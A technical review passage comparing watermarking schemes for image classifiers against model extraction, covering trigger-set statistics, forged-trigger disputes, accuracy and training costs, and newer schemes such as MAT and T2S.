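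The CIFAR-100 figures agree fairly well, given the spread of about 10 points in the two experiments that report one. On CIFAR-10, the two later groups found that surrogates kept nearly three times as much of the watermark as Jia and colleagues had reported. Jia and colleagues subtracted the rate at which unwatermarked models give the secret label, but this explains little of the gap because Kim and colleagues measured that rate at only about 2%.

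The two later groups also found that the surrogate scored higher on the watermark than the source model, which is odd for a watermark that weakens when copied. The choice of trigger images may be responsible. For residual networks on the CIFAR datasets, Jia and colleagues used SVHN house numbers as triggers, because forcing one CIFAR class to overlap with another reduced accuracy more. The house numbers look alike and all have the same secret label.

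A surrogate that was not trained on house numbers will tend to put them all in the same class. Its watermark score is high if that is the target class and close to zero otherwise. The score would then depend less on how much of the watermark the surrogate had learned than on which class it assigned to these unfamiliar images. That would explain both the large spreads and a copy that outscores the original, though none of the three experiments tested it.

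### What a score proves

Trigger-set accuracy is evidence of theft only if honest models score lower. Suppose a suspected ten-class model returns the secret label on 7 of 100 trigger images. If an honest model matched each trigger with a probability of 10%, as it would by guessing, it would get 7 or more matches about 88% of the time, so the result would not be evidence of theft. If the probability were only 2%, it would get 7 or more matches about 0.4% of the time, and the result would be fairly strong evidence. The owner therefore has to measure the match rate on independently trained, unwatermarked networks.

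Kim and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, unwatermarked networks matched about 2% of the labels in the entangled and smoothed schemes' trigger sets, and none in the margin scheme's. To reject chance at the 95% level, an owner needs 6 matches in 100 if the chance rate is 2%, and 16 if it is 10%. The smoothed scheme's surrogates averaged 7.67 matches after soft-label theft and 6.33 after hard-label theft, so a typical one would narrowly pass the test at the measured 2% rate and fail it at the assumed 10% rate.

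This calculation treats each trigger as a separate trial, which is reasonable when each has its own random label. It's less safe when all the triggers look similar and have the same label, because an honest model may then match many of them or none. To measure the effect directly, Lukas and colleagues generated 100 trigger sets of 100 images each for every scheme and tested them on 30 unwatermarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then estimated the score that an honest model would exceed only 5% of the time.

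| Trigger set | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract images with random labels | 15.04% | 0.66% |
| Images with an overlaid pattern and one shared label | 7.17% | 0.18% |
| Entangled scheme | 5.18% | 16.38% |

The thresholds for random labels are close to the chance rates of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The entangled scheme's ImageNet threshold, however, is about 160 times the chance rate, so an owner who relied on the chance rate there would accuse honest competitors. The second row is also relevant to the smoothed scheme, because Bansal and colleagues used text overlays with a shared label. The soft-label surrogate's 7.67% is barely above the 7.17% threshold, and the hard-label surrogate's 6.33% is below it.

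The honest networks used as controls also have to resemble the ones that competitors build. Lukas and colleagues found a threshold of 53.30% on CIFAR-10 for triggers near the decision boundary, such as those of Le Merrer and colleagues. Lukas and colleagues point out that an honest competitor who uses adversarial training will match more of these triggers without having seen the owner's model.

The margin scheme has an advantage that its trigger-set accuracy alone doesn't show, because an honest model matches a randomly mislabelled photograph only if it makes that particular mistake. A model that misclassifies 12% of images, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would match about 1.3% of the triggers. The probability of it matching ten or more out of 100 by chance would be about one in a million. If honest models match as rarely as this estimate suggests, the 10% that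 Li and colleagues measured for the margin scheme after hard-label theft could support an accusation, even though random guessing among ten classes would also score about 10%.

### How many queries the owner needs

Jia and colleagues calculated how many queries an owner needs to claim ownership with 95% confidence, assuming that an honest model gives the secret label as often as random guessing would. If the suspected model gives the secret label more than 23% of the time, 30 queries, the fewest for which their normal approximation holds, are enough. Their limit of 100 queries corresponds to 18.74%, the lowest rate they observed for their scheme. They had subtracted the unwatermarked model's rate from that figure, so the real rate was somewhat higher and the owner would need fewer queries.

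The number of queries needed rises as the suspected model's rate approaches the honest one, roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If a surrogate gave the secret label 12% of the time and honest models gave it 10% of the time, the owner would need well over a thousand queries. An owner whose watermark is a pattern can probably supply them by adding the pattern to more pictures, but one whose source model has memorised 100 individual photographs can't, because sending the same photograph again normally produces the same answer.

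Kim and colleagues also report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ for the margin scheme on all three CIFAR-10 surrogates. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the suspected model were not stolen.) They average the p-values from three runs using the harmonic mean, which the smallest value dominates. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01, 0.01 and 10⁻¹⁰ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, even though two of the runs gave only modest evidence. The trigger-set accuracies and their spreads are a better guide to what an owner can expect from a single theft.

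All these tests assume that the thief answers trigger images in the same way as other images. Lee and colleagues tested a thief who tries to recognise the triggers and return random labels for them. The thief trains one autoencoder per class on ordinary images and flags any image that the autoencoder reproduces badly. On an even mix of trigger and ordinary images for the entangled scheme, this thief told the two apart with 98.55% accuracy on MNIST, 92.19% on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB and 52.47% on CIFAR-10, which is hardly better than guessing.

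Jia and colleagues tested two standard anomaly detectors on Fashion-MNIST. The detectors caught 99.93% and 92.82% of the triggers, but they also rejected enough ordinary images to lower accuracy by 7.00 and 8.64 points. Whether filtering is worthwhile for the thief therefore depends on the detector and the dataset.

### Triggers invented after the event

Even a very low honest rate proves nothing if the claimant chose the triggers after seeing the suspected model's answers. The margin scheme's soft-label surrogate misclassifies 8.83% of CIFAR-10 test images. Someone with the 10,000 test images and query access could collect about 880 of its mistakes, present any 100 as a secret trigger set, and show a perfect score, while the real owner of the source model would score only 82%.

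A thief with the weights can deliberately produce false triggers. Lee and colleagues extracted surrogates from watermarked models, then used gradient descent to alter images almost invisibly until the surrogate gave labels of the thief's choosing. For surrogates of the entangled scheme, these false triggers scored 97% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. The owner's genuine triggers scored 52.02% and 35.68%, so a judge who compared only the scores would rule for the thief.

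Adi and colleagues' remedy is for owners to publish a commitment to their triggers before any dispute. This stops a claimant who must see the model before making triggers, but not one who uses transferable triggers, which are altered images that mislead many models trained on the same task. A dishonest claimant could commit to a set of these, wait for a competitor to release a model, and then accuse the competitor of theft. Testing the triggers on independent networks would expose this, because those networks would match them too. But the judge would have to choose the networks, since a claimant could pick ones that the images don't fool.

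Lee and colleagues propose another check, in which the judge asks both parties for a working model without the watermark. They argue that the real owner can produce one, while the thief has only the watermarked copy. A thief who could remove the watermark would have deployed the clean version, and no dispute would have arisen. However, all three schemes embed the watermark while training the network from scratch, so the owner has a clean version only if they train a second network and keep it.

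The thief can also remove the owner's watermark and then add a new one. Lee and colleagues tested this by extracting a surrogate and then fine-tuning it with the thief's own triggers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the owner's entangled trigger set fell from 52.02% to 12.08%, while accuracy on the thief's was almost 100%. On MNIST, accuracy on the owner's trigger set was still 100% after the same treatment.

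Jia and colleagues propose a defence against thieves who add a second watermark without removing the first. The owner prunes the disputed network and continues training it on images that the owner's model has labelled. In their experiment, this procedure removed the thief's watermark with fewer than 10% of the neurons pruned, and the owner's watermark survived. They explain that the labels carry information about the owner's watermark but not the thief's.

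This test requires the disputed model's weights, so it suits a court more than a preliminary investigation. Its outcome also depends on who supplies the labels, so a judge would probably have to run it twice, once with labels from each party's model, and look for the watermark that survives both times. The test also does not clearly settle a dispute over invented triggers, which involve no second watermark that pruning could remove.

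### Tests by other groups

Lukas and colleagues tested the entangled scheme on larger networks, a wide 28-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet. They counted a watermark as removed if the surrogate scored below the measured threshold and lost no more than five points of test accuracy. The attacker and defender could each choose their best settings from a list. When the thief trained a surrogate of the same design from random weights on the source model's probabilities, the entangled watermark survived on both datasets, unlike most of the eleven schemes in the study. When the surrogate had a different design (DenseNet-121), the entangled watermark survived on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

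Transfer learning was more damaging. The thief fine-tunes a network pretrained on other images, using the source model's answers, and this removed the entangled watermark on both datasets. It also needed only about 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, compared with about 20,000 for ordinary extraction from random weights. On ImageNet it took 23 hours of computing instead of 100 and cost about $10. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the entangled watermark depends on simple visual features in the network's early layers, which a pretrained network already has and doesn't relearn from the source model.

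In the three-way comparison, Kim and colleagues started every surrogate from random weights on the grounds that the thief can't obtain the source model's parameters. But a thief can still download a freely available network pretrained for an unrelated task. The comparison therefore leaves out the effective attack on the entangled scheme that needs the fewest resources, and the margin scheme's 82% doesn't show how well it would resist that attack.

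Lee and colleagues, two of whom later worked on the margin scheme, studied the entangled scheme on five datasets. The thief in their study had no training images and queried the source model with half of the test set and with pictures from another dataset. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate of the entangled model gave 52.02% of the secret labels. The surrogate of a model with a plain watermark, which used images from an unrelated dataset as triggers, gave 95.26%.

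The thief's choice of queries probably explains why this seems to contradict the explanation of why plain watermarks disappear. A source model may learn to assign unfamiliar-looking pictures to the secret class, and a thief who queries it with unfamiliar pictures will copy that behavior. The findings of Lukas and colleagues fit this. Almost all the watermarks on CIFAR-10, including the entangled one, survived when the thief queried with images from a different dataset, but the plain watermark with unrelated triggers disappeared when the queries came from the owner's own domain. Extraction with the owner's training images, as in the three-way comparison, is therefore the harder test for a watermark.

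The conclusions of Lee and colleagues also depend heavily on the score they require as proof. Across 55 watermarked models (eleven schemes on five datasets), ordinary extraction defeated the watermark in 16 if 10% trigger-set accuracy was enough to prove ownership, and in 26 if 80% was required. Extraction also sharply lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the two datasets with the most classes, so some of the low trigger-set scores there, such as the entangled scheme's 8.04% on TinyImageNet, may come from surrogates too inaccurate for a thief to want.

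The 2025 study by Ngo and colleagues covers copied weights that a thief has fine-tuned, not extraction. It offers an owner with a weak score another kind of evidence. The owner or an impartial third party retrains the suspected model on the owner's ordinary training data and checks whether trigger-set accuracy rises. Ngo and colleagues argue that it should rise only if the model once carried the watermark. The test needs either the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the suspected model. It doesn't help with a surrogate that started from random weights, because these lie too far from the source model's.

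## What each scheme costs in accuracy, training, verification and inference

Even if no one ever steals the model, watermarking makes the classifier less accurate and training slower, and someone has to test suspected copies. The published accuracy losses are hard to compare because each group measured against its own baseline.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

The table gives test accuracy as each group reported it. The baseline is a plain trigger-set watermark for the entangled and margin schemes and an unwatermarked network for the smoothed scheme. This difference matters little because Adi and colleagues found that a plain watermark barely changes accuracy.

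| Scheme | Dataset | Baseline | Watermarked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | MNIST | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.12 |
| Entangled | Fashion-MNIST | 90.48% | 90.31% | 0.17 |
| Entangled | Speech Commands | 98.11% | 97.50% | 0.61 |
| Entangled | Fashion-MNIST, residual network | 91.64% | 88.33% | 3.31 |
| Entangled | CIFAR-10 | 85.82% | 85.41% | 0.41 |
| Entangled | CIFAR-100 | 54.11% | 53.85% | 0.26 |
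| Smoothed | MNIST | 99.5% | 99.4% | 0.1 |
| Smoothed | CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 86.0% | 3.3 |
| Smoothed | CIFAR-100 | 68.28% | 67.23% | 1.1 |
| Margin | CIFAR-10 | 93.10% | 87.81% | 5.29 |

The entangled scheme's average accuracy loss of 0.81 percentage points comes mostly from the residual network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The other five networks lost 0.31 points on average. The smoothed scheme lost less accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which Bansal and colleagues take as a sign that the loss does not grow with the difficulty of the task.

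In the shared tests by Kim and colleagues, the entangled and smoothed schemes lost much more accuracy than in their original papers. Kim and colleagues did not report a plain watermark on CIFAR-100, but they tested dataset inference, which checks whether a suspected model has learned from the owner's training data. Dataset inference leaves the owner's training unchanged, so its source model can serve as the CIFAR-100 reference. The last column comes from *Reliable Model Watermarking*, which tested 18-layer residual networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

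| Source model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 93.10% | 70.97 ± 0.74% | 98.32 ± 0.54% |
| Entangled | 86.10 ± 0.54% | 55.11 ± 1.67% | 95.92 ± 0.64% |
| Smoothed | 84.17 ± 1.01% | 59.87 ± 2.78% | 97.24 ± 0.17% |
| Margin | 87.81 ± 0.76% | 62.13 ± 4.36% | 89.80 ± 1.07% |

The margin scheme was the most accurate of the three on CIFAR-10, 5.3 points below the reference, and the least accurate on Imagenette, 8.5 points below it. It also led on CIFAR-100, but by less than the variation between runs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the scheme's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.14% in the test of filtering by energy score and 89.47% in the test of a boundary-copying attack.

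On CIFAR-100, the entangled scheme appears to lose 0.26 points of accuracy in the paper by Jia and colleagues and almost 16 in the paper by Kim and colleagues. The two entangled networks are about equally accurate, at 53.85% and 55.11%, but the baselines differ by about 17 points. Kim and colleagues ran Jia and colleagues' code, so much of the apparent 16-point loss probably comes from a training recipe that produces weak CIFAR-100 networks with or without entanglement. The 0.26-point loss is not conclusive either, because a network that already misclassifies almost half of its test images may have little accuracy left to lose.

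The margin scheme can leave the owner with a less accurate classifier than a thief who has the owner's training images. On CIFAR-10, the source model scored 87.81%, while a surrogate trained only on its top answers scored 91.88%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 62.13% and 70.65%. A surrogate trained on the source model's answers to the owner's training images learns from labels that are almost all correct, and it doesn't have to fit the 100 contradictory labels that the source model does.

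Average accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. *Reliable Model Watermarking* demonstrates this with a deliberately crude scheme, in which the owner relabels unaltered images of one class as another and trains on them after every ordinary batch. Surrogates kept the watermark very well, but in the extreme case the network assigned every image of the first class to the second. Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 still fell by only about one point, because each class makes up a hundredth of the test set. Owners should therefore check accuracy class by class, especially with the entangled scheme, which ties its watermark to a single class.

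### Training time

Most of the work in training is computing gradients. The computer runs each image forward through the network to get an answer, then works backward to find how the weights should change. Counting these forward-backward passes gives a rough comparison of how much computation each scheme needs for training.

For the entangled scheme, Jia and colleagues recommend about half as many trigger images as ordinary ones, and estimate that the network then trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data. The triggers alone bring the total to 1.5 times. Each trigger batch also contains images of the target class, and if there are as many of these as triggers, the total reaches 2 times. The soft nearest neighbour loss also compares every pair of images in the batch at three layers of the residual networks. For 128 images that is 8,128 pairs per layer, which probably takes little computation compared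 with running the images through the network.

Tuning is likely to take more compute, because the watermark's strength depends heavily on the settings. On Speech Commands, many of the settings that Jia and colleagues tried left almost no watermark. An owner who tries ten settings does the work of 15 to 20 ordinary training runs. One optional adjustment to the trigger images also requires training a separate, unwatermarked network. Jia and colleagues suggest reducing the work by entangling only the last layers, which seemed to give the same protection and slightly better accuracy.

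The smoothed scheme computes 2,000 gradients for each trigger batch, 100 at each of 20 noise levels. With 100 trigger images, that makes 200,000 single-image forward and backward passes per epoch. Bansal and colleagues trained on 25,000 images, half of CIFAR-10, so by this count an epoch should take about nine times as long as usual. They report only a two-fold increase in computing time and do not explain how they measured it. That figure would fit a trigger set of one or two dozen images, or fewer noise draws than the algorithm specifies. It would be safer to time the procedure before relying on either number.

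In the margin scheme, every update includes 25 trigger images. Each needs five forward-backward passes to find the worst alteration and a sixth to train on it, which adds 150 passes per update. With an ordinary batch of 128 images, training takes about 2.2 times as long. An epoch on CIFAR-10 then has about 390 updates, in which the network trains on each ordinary image once and on each trigger image almost 100 times.

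The next table extends these counts to a larger dataset, again with 100 triggers and batches of 128. It gives total work as a multiple of training without a watermark.

| Scheme | Extra round trips | 50,000 images | 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain watermark, 25 triggers per update | 25 per update | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Entangled, before tuning | half to all of the dataset per epoch | 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 |
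| Smoothed | 200,000 per epoch | 5 | 1.2 |
| Margin | 150 per update | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The smoothed scheme seems to add little computation to training on large datasets because it trains on the triggers only once per epoch. It is uncertain whether that would be enough to embed the watermark when training on a million images, since Bansal and colleagues tested nothing larger than CIFAR-100.

Measured times are scarce. *SEW* (2026), which describes a later watermarking method, reports that an epoch for a VGG16 network on CIFAR-10 took 72.83 seconds with ordinary watermarking and 73.91 seconds with the new method, an increase of 1.5%. The owner runs the method's slow step, calibrating a noise level, only once every 100 training steps. The margin scheme could also save time by training on its triggers less often, but this might weaken the watermark. In the crude relabelling scheme, training on the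 triggers less often reduced the harm to accuracy on the mislabelled class, but the share of the watermark that surrogates kept fell quickly.

### Checking a suspected copy

None of the three schemes slows ordinary predictions, because the owner deploys a network of the usual size and each customer's image passes through it once. Pautov and colleagues write that every scheme they compared with their own, including these three, either changes the source model's training or makes inference computationally heavy. All three do change training. Smoothing would make inference computationally heavy only if the owner also used many noisy copies of the network to answer customers, but Bansal and colleagues add noise only when they check for the watermark.

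Verifying a parameter-smoothed watermark takes more computing than a black-box test. For a certificate, the owner runs 100 trigger images through each of 10,000 noised copies of the model. That is a million forward passes, as many as 20 epochs of CIFAR-10 training would need, but with no backward passes, so it takes far less computing than training did. The owner computes the certificate once, on the source model. Estimating the median trigger accuracy of a suspected copy takes fewer samples, since with 100 noised copies the sample median will usually lie between the true 40th and 60th percentiles. Getting the suspected model's parameters, probably through a court, is harder than doing the computation.

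Black-box checks cost only queries, and the number depends on the standard of proof. Jia and colleagues need fewer than 100 queries for 95% confidence when the watermark succeeds 18.74% of the time. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Honeytrace*, set a much stricter standard, with one false accusation in 10,000 and a 1% chance of missing a real copy. They calculate the number of queries as

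N = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

where z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and depend on the two error rates (here 3.89 and 2.33), and d is the watermark success rate. A success rate of 10% then requires 7,730 queries, and 18.74% about 2,200.

The formula overstates the number of queries needed when the success rate is used directly as d. In the formula, d is the difference between the two models' rates divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Using the success rate directly assumes a standard deviation of 1, but yes-or-no answers cannot have one above 0.5, so a quarter of the queries would be enough. Verifying the weakest entangled surrogate would still take about 550 queries, several times Jia and colleagues' figure.

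The owner also needs unwatermarked networks to measure how often they match the watermark, and Lukas and colleagues used 30 of them on CIFAR-10. Each one requires a full training run unless a suitable network is available to download, so this could take more compute than embedding the watermark.

### Marking the answers instead of the network

Neural Honeytrace, the scheme of Xu and colleagues, needs no retraining. The owner leaves the network unchanged and adds a step that alters some of its answers before the API returns them. This adds work at inference instead of training, and shifts the burden from the owner to the customers who receive altered answers.

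The owner first makes a set of watermark images by splicing ordinary pictures together, and stores their representations at the network's last hidden layer. When a query arrives, the server computes its similarity to them:

s = d − (average squared distance from the query to the stored representations)

The server clips s to the range from 0 to 1. The constant d, 0.85 for CIFAR-10, sets how close an image must be before the server alters its answer. If the network gives its top class a probability of at least 0.95, the server uses s² instead of s, so confident answers change less.

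The server then blends the network's class scores with reference scores for a secret target class, weighting them 1 − s² and s² respectively. With probability s³, it instead returns the reference scores with a little random variation. For example, an average squared distance of 0.35 gives s = 0.5, so the blend is one-quarter reference scores and the server replaces the answer 12.5% of the time. If the network was at least 95% confident, s drops to 0.25, the reference share to about 6% and the chance of replacement to 1.6%. Pictures at a distance of 0.85 or more get the network's own answer.

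A surrogate trained on these answers learns that the target class becomes more likely the more a picture resembles the watermark images. It can extend this pattern to the watermark images themselves, even though the thief never sends them. A slight blend rarely changes the top class, so the random replacements handle the case where the thief sees only that class. Over thousands of queries, they make the share of pictures with the target label rise with similarity.

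Xu and colleagues measured the accuracy that customers would get and compared it with that of entangled networks:

| Dataset | Neural Honeytrace | Entangled |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.37% | 90.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.10% | 70.61% |
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 82.97% | 83.11% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 80.13% | 82.40% |

The entangled scheme did far better here on CIFAR-100 than in Kim and colleagues' test, partly because these networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Neural Honeytrace did worst on birds, perhaps because the species look alike and more of the ordinary pictures lie close to a watermark image.

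The errors also differ in kind from those of a watermarked network. A customer whose picture resembles a watermark sometimes gets an answer that the server has deliberately changed, and may get a different answer by sending the picture again. Customers who rely on the full probabilities get distorted values.

The watermark lowers the accuracy of a thief's surrogate more than the accuracy customers get. When Xu and colleagues extracted a surrogate by querying the CIFAR-10 network with TinyImageNet pictures, the watermark succeeded on 65.00% of triggers, compared with 39.90% for the entangled scheme, and the surrogate's test accuracy was 83.23%, compared with 88.71%. Over ten extraction attacks, the lowest watermark success rate was 36.60%, compared with 2.10% for the entangled scheme. On bird images, a simple extraction produced a surrogate with 42.61% accuracy, compared with 73.33% when the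 source model used the entangled scheme.

These gains depend on the thief sending unfamiliar images, for which the server often alters its answers. When the thief queried with CIFAR-10's training images, watermark success fell to 29.20% and the surrogate's accuracy rose to 89.37%. The server treats such a thief much like an honest customer, so any setting that leaves an honest customer's answers unaltered also leaves the thief's unaltered.

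Each prediction is slightly slower because the server has to read out the hidden layer and compare it with the stored representations. Xu and colleagues report that this extra time becomes a smaller share of the total as the data become more complex. In return, the owner can change or remove the watermark without retraining. But the watermark is not in the network itself, so someone who copies the weights gets a model without it. *Reliable Model Watermarking* gives the same warning about watermarks that work by altering an API's answers.

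### Easier targets for evasion attacks

In an evasion attack, someone alters images slightly to make a classifier err. The attacker may be a customer with no wish to copy the model. *Reliable Model Watermarking* argues that watermarked networks are vulnerable to these attacks because they learn shortcuts from wrong labels, so that small features override the rest of the image. An attacker can search for these shortcuts without knowing the owner's triggers.

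The experiments used the Imagenette networks and two attacks. The universal attack uses one pattern of at most 200 pixels, under 0.5% of the image, meant to cause errors on any picture. The tailored attack changes at most 50 pixels, under 0.1%, with a separate change computed for each picture. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

| Model | Universal attack | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|
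| No watermark | 2.44 ± 0.80% | 32.36 ± 1.76% |
| Entangled | 83.20 ± 4.55% | 84.76 ± 5.04% |
| Smoothed | 71.04 ± 11.24% | 72.48 ± 12.76% |
| Margin | 12.28 ± 1.37% | 38.88 ± 0.66% |
| Correctly labelled triggers | 2.52 ± 0.36% | 21.20 ± 0.93% |

The universal attack succeeded about 30 times as often on the entangled and smoothed networks as on the unwatermarked one. Neural Cleanse did not flag Jia and colleagues' entangled network, but an attacker doesn't have to recover the trigger, because any small pattern that makes the network predict the target class is enough.

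The margin scheme's increases were much smaller, at 9.84 and 6.52 points, probably because its random labels give it no single target class. Its network was also the least accurate of these on unaltered images. The choice of attacks may exaggerate the scheme's advantage, because making large changes to a few pixels resembles adding a small square or text overlay, the sort of trigger that the entangled and smoothed schemes use. The schemes might rank differently under an attack that changes every pixel slightly.

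*Reliable Model Watermarking* replaces wrong labels with correct ones. The owner steers a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step, towards pictures that clearly show one class but that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. The steering can act on the starting noise, each step and the finished picture. The owner then trains the source model to label these pictures correctly, so it learns to recognise difficult examples instead of memorising exceptions.

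To help the watermark pass to surrogates, the owner trains the network to give similar answers when random patches of an image are missing, and softens the probabilities that the API returns so that they reveal more about the wrong classes. To protect against fine-tuning, the training also favours weights that can change slightly without changing the network's behaviour. The watermarked network reached 98.00% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 98.32% for the unwatermarked network, and the tailored attack's success rate was 11.16 percentage points lower on the watermarked network.

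Correct labels make false accusations possible again, since a good enough independent model would also pass the test. The owner therefore keeps an equally large control set of generated pictures that the source model still gets wrong. The evidence is the suspected model's accuracy on the triggers minus its accuracy on the control set. A strong independent model should do well on both sets and score near zero, while a copy should do well only on the triggers.

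## Later schemes: better-chosen trigger samples and rehearsed theft

Kim and colleagues choose their trigger images and secret labels at random, so the source model may have to learn to label an ordinary photograph of a truck as a frog. Li and colleagues instead look for images that already resemble a second class and use that class as the secret label. In other groups' schemes, the owner rehearses the theft during training by making a practice copy of the source model, and adjusts the source model until the copy carries the watermark.

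### Images that already look like two classes

Li and colleagues call their scheme MAT, after "multi-view data", their term for images that show features of more than one class. Their example is a horse with the colouring of a dog. If a network represents this image as 0.2 of the typical horse feature plus 0.8 of the typical dog feature, and the owner labels it "dog", the network can produce that label from the dog feature it already uses for real dogs.

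When a thief queries the source model with pictures of dogs, the model labels them "dog", and the surrogate learns to connect the same feature with the same class. The surrogate will then probably label the horse "dog" too. If the owner had chosen the label "ship", nothing in the picture would have supported it, and the source model would have had to memorise details that the thief's queries never involve.

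To find suitable images, the owner first trains an ordinary network for 200 epochs and looks at its logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. If M_j(x) is the score of image x for class j, and y is the true class, the logit-margin loss is

LM(x) = ( max over j ≠ y of M_j(x) ) − M_y(x)

The loss is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the true class. It is negative for a correctly classified image and close to 0 when two classes nearly tie. A cat picture that scores 9.0 for cat and 8.6 for dog has a loss of −0.4, while one that scores 14 and 3 has a loss of −11. The owner takes the 100 training images with the highest losses and relabels each as its runner-up class.

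The owner then trains the source model on the loss

loss = L(θ; D) + L(θ; T) + α · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖ f(xᵢ) − μ(yᵢ′) ‖

D is the ordinary data and T is the m trigger images xᵢ with their secret labels yᵢ′. The first two terms are those of the plain watermark. In the third term, f(x) is the network's internal representation of an image x, and μ(c) is the average representation of class c, which the owner recalculates after each epoch. This term is small when each trigger's representation is near the average for its secret class, and α sets its weight.

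The margin scheme also uses ordinary photographs, but its margin is a distance in pixels, which training enlarges. Li and colleagues instead compare two class scores and choose images where the gap is small. Such an image lies close to the decision boundary, so a slight shift of the boundary is enough to move it into the runner-up class. A random image usually lies deep inside its own class, so relabeling it distorts the boundary more.

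MAT has more in common with the entangled scheme, since both bring the representations of triggers and ordinary images together. The entangled scheme mixes marked images with a single target class at several layers. MAT adds no pattern, but gives each trigger its own secret class and moves the trigger's representation towards that class's average.

Li and colleagues criticise the margin scheme because its search for the worst alteration slows training. MAT avoids that search but requires a full extra training run to find the triggers. By a rough count, this doubles the work, so MAT adds about as much as the margin scheme does. An owner who already has an unwatermarked classifier can skip the extra run.

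### How MAT compares with the smoothed and margin schemes

Li and colleagues gave the owner half of each training set and the thief the other half. Every surrogate started from random weights. The next table lists trigger-set accuracy after soft-label extraction and after hard-label extraction, in that order. ViT is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another instead of using convolutions.

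| Dataset and network | Plain | Smoothed | Margin | MAT, no feature term | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | 0% / 4% | 2% / 2% | 46% / 10% | 52% / 37% | 74% / 56% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0% / 1% | 1% / 3% | 16% / 6% | 65% / 47% | 68% / 49% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 0% / 0% | 10% / 10% | 1% / 0% | 55% / 50% | 58% / 47% |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer residual | 2% / 1% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1% | 62% / 9% | 77% / 9% |
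| ImageNet, ViT | 1% / 4% | not tested | 9% / 1% | 82% / 10% | 82% / 6% |

The source models had these accuracies on ordinary test images:

| Dataset and network | Plain | Smoothed | Margin | MAT, no feature term | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer residual | 90.40% | 91.10% | 83.80% | 91.70% | 87.90% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 86.60% | 88.00% | 80.20% | 86.40% | 85.90% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 94.90% | 17.61% | 92.60% | 97.70% | 97.60% |
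| CIFAR-100, 18-layer residual | 64.30% | 66.80% | 60.95% | 66.02% | 61.20% |
| ImageNet, ViT | 75.30% | not tested | 70.06% | 74.94% | 76.25% |

MAT kept more of the watermark than the margin scheme in every row and was also more accurate. With residual networks, the feature term raised trigger-set accuracy after soft-label extraction by 22 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, but lowered test accuracy by 3.8 and 4.8 points respectively. On ImageNet it did not raise trigger-set accuracy.

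The hard-label results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet provide little evidence about any of the schemes, because the surrogates reached only about 15% and 6% test accuracy, too low to be useful to a thief.

To find out whether the images or the labels matter more, Li and colleagues replaced each in turn with random ones and measured trigger-set accuracy after extraction. On CIFAR-10, random images with runner-up labels scored 12% and MAT's images with random labels scored 32%, both far below the full scheme's 74%. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures were 56%, 15% and 77%, so the runner-up labels mattered more there.

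The supply of suitable trigger images is limited. When Li and colleagues doubled the CIFAR-10 trigger set from 100 to 200 images, the number of triggers that worked in the surrogate rose only from 75 to 88. MAT also beat the margin scheme when the thief queried with SVHN house numbers (67% against 39%) and when the surrogate was a VGG11 network (62% against 43%).

### Honest models make the same mistakes

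An independent network that has never seen the dog-coloured horse may, like the surrogate, classify it as a dog, because the runner-up class is the most natural mistake. An honest competitor's network will therefore match some of MAT's secret labels by accident.

Li and colleagues' p-values are evidence of this problem. They compared each surrogate with a clean network trained on the same data without the triggers. On CIFAR-10, after soft-label extraction, the margin scheme's 46% gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, while MAT's 74% gave a weaker one of about 10⁻¹¹. After hard-label extraction, MAT without the feature term reached 37%, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹, which is too weak to count as evidence of theft.

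If each model answered 100 trigger images, these p-values are consistent with a clean network giving MAT's secret labels on 25–30% of the images for CIFAR-10, just under 20% for CIFAR-100, and nearly 50% for ImageNet. The 82% on ImageNet is therefore much less impressive than it looks, although its p-value of about 10⁻⁷ is still strong evidence.

Pautov and colleagues measured the same effect directly in their scheme, which also selects triggers instead of training for them. They blend pairs of images and add random noise to the weights of 64 copies of the source model. They keep a blend only if all the copies give it the same label as the source model. On CIFAR-10, surrogates matched 85.10% of the labels after soft-label extraction and 73.70% after hard-label extraction, and the source model lost no accuracy.

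Independent networks of five designs, all trained on CIFAR-10, matched 53% to 58% of the trigger labels. Many honest networks also agree on the images that 64 noisy copies agree on. An owner who uses either scheme has to measure the honest match rate carefully, because the gap between a thief's rate and a competitor's is much narrower than you would expect from the trigger-set accuracy. The margin scheme's random labels largely avoid this problem.

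### T2S: practising the theft

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, change the way the owner embeds the watermark, and their method works with several kinds of trigger. The name stands for "Tuning to Survive". The owner begins with two networks: a source model with a plain trigger-set watermark, and an unwatermarked classifier that will act as a practice surrogate. Both train for 40 epochs. The owner then repeats a short cycle:

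1. The source model, with weights θ, labels a batch of ordinary training images with its full class probabilities.
2. The practice surrogate, with weights φ, takes one training step towards those answers, as a thief's model would.
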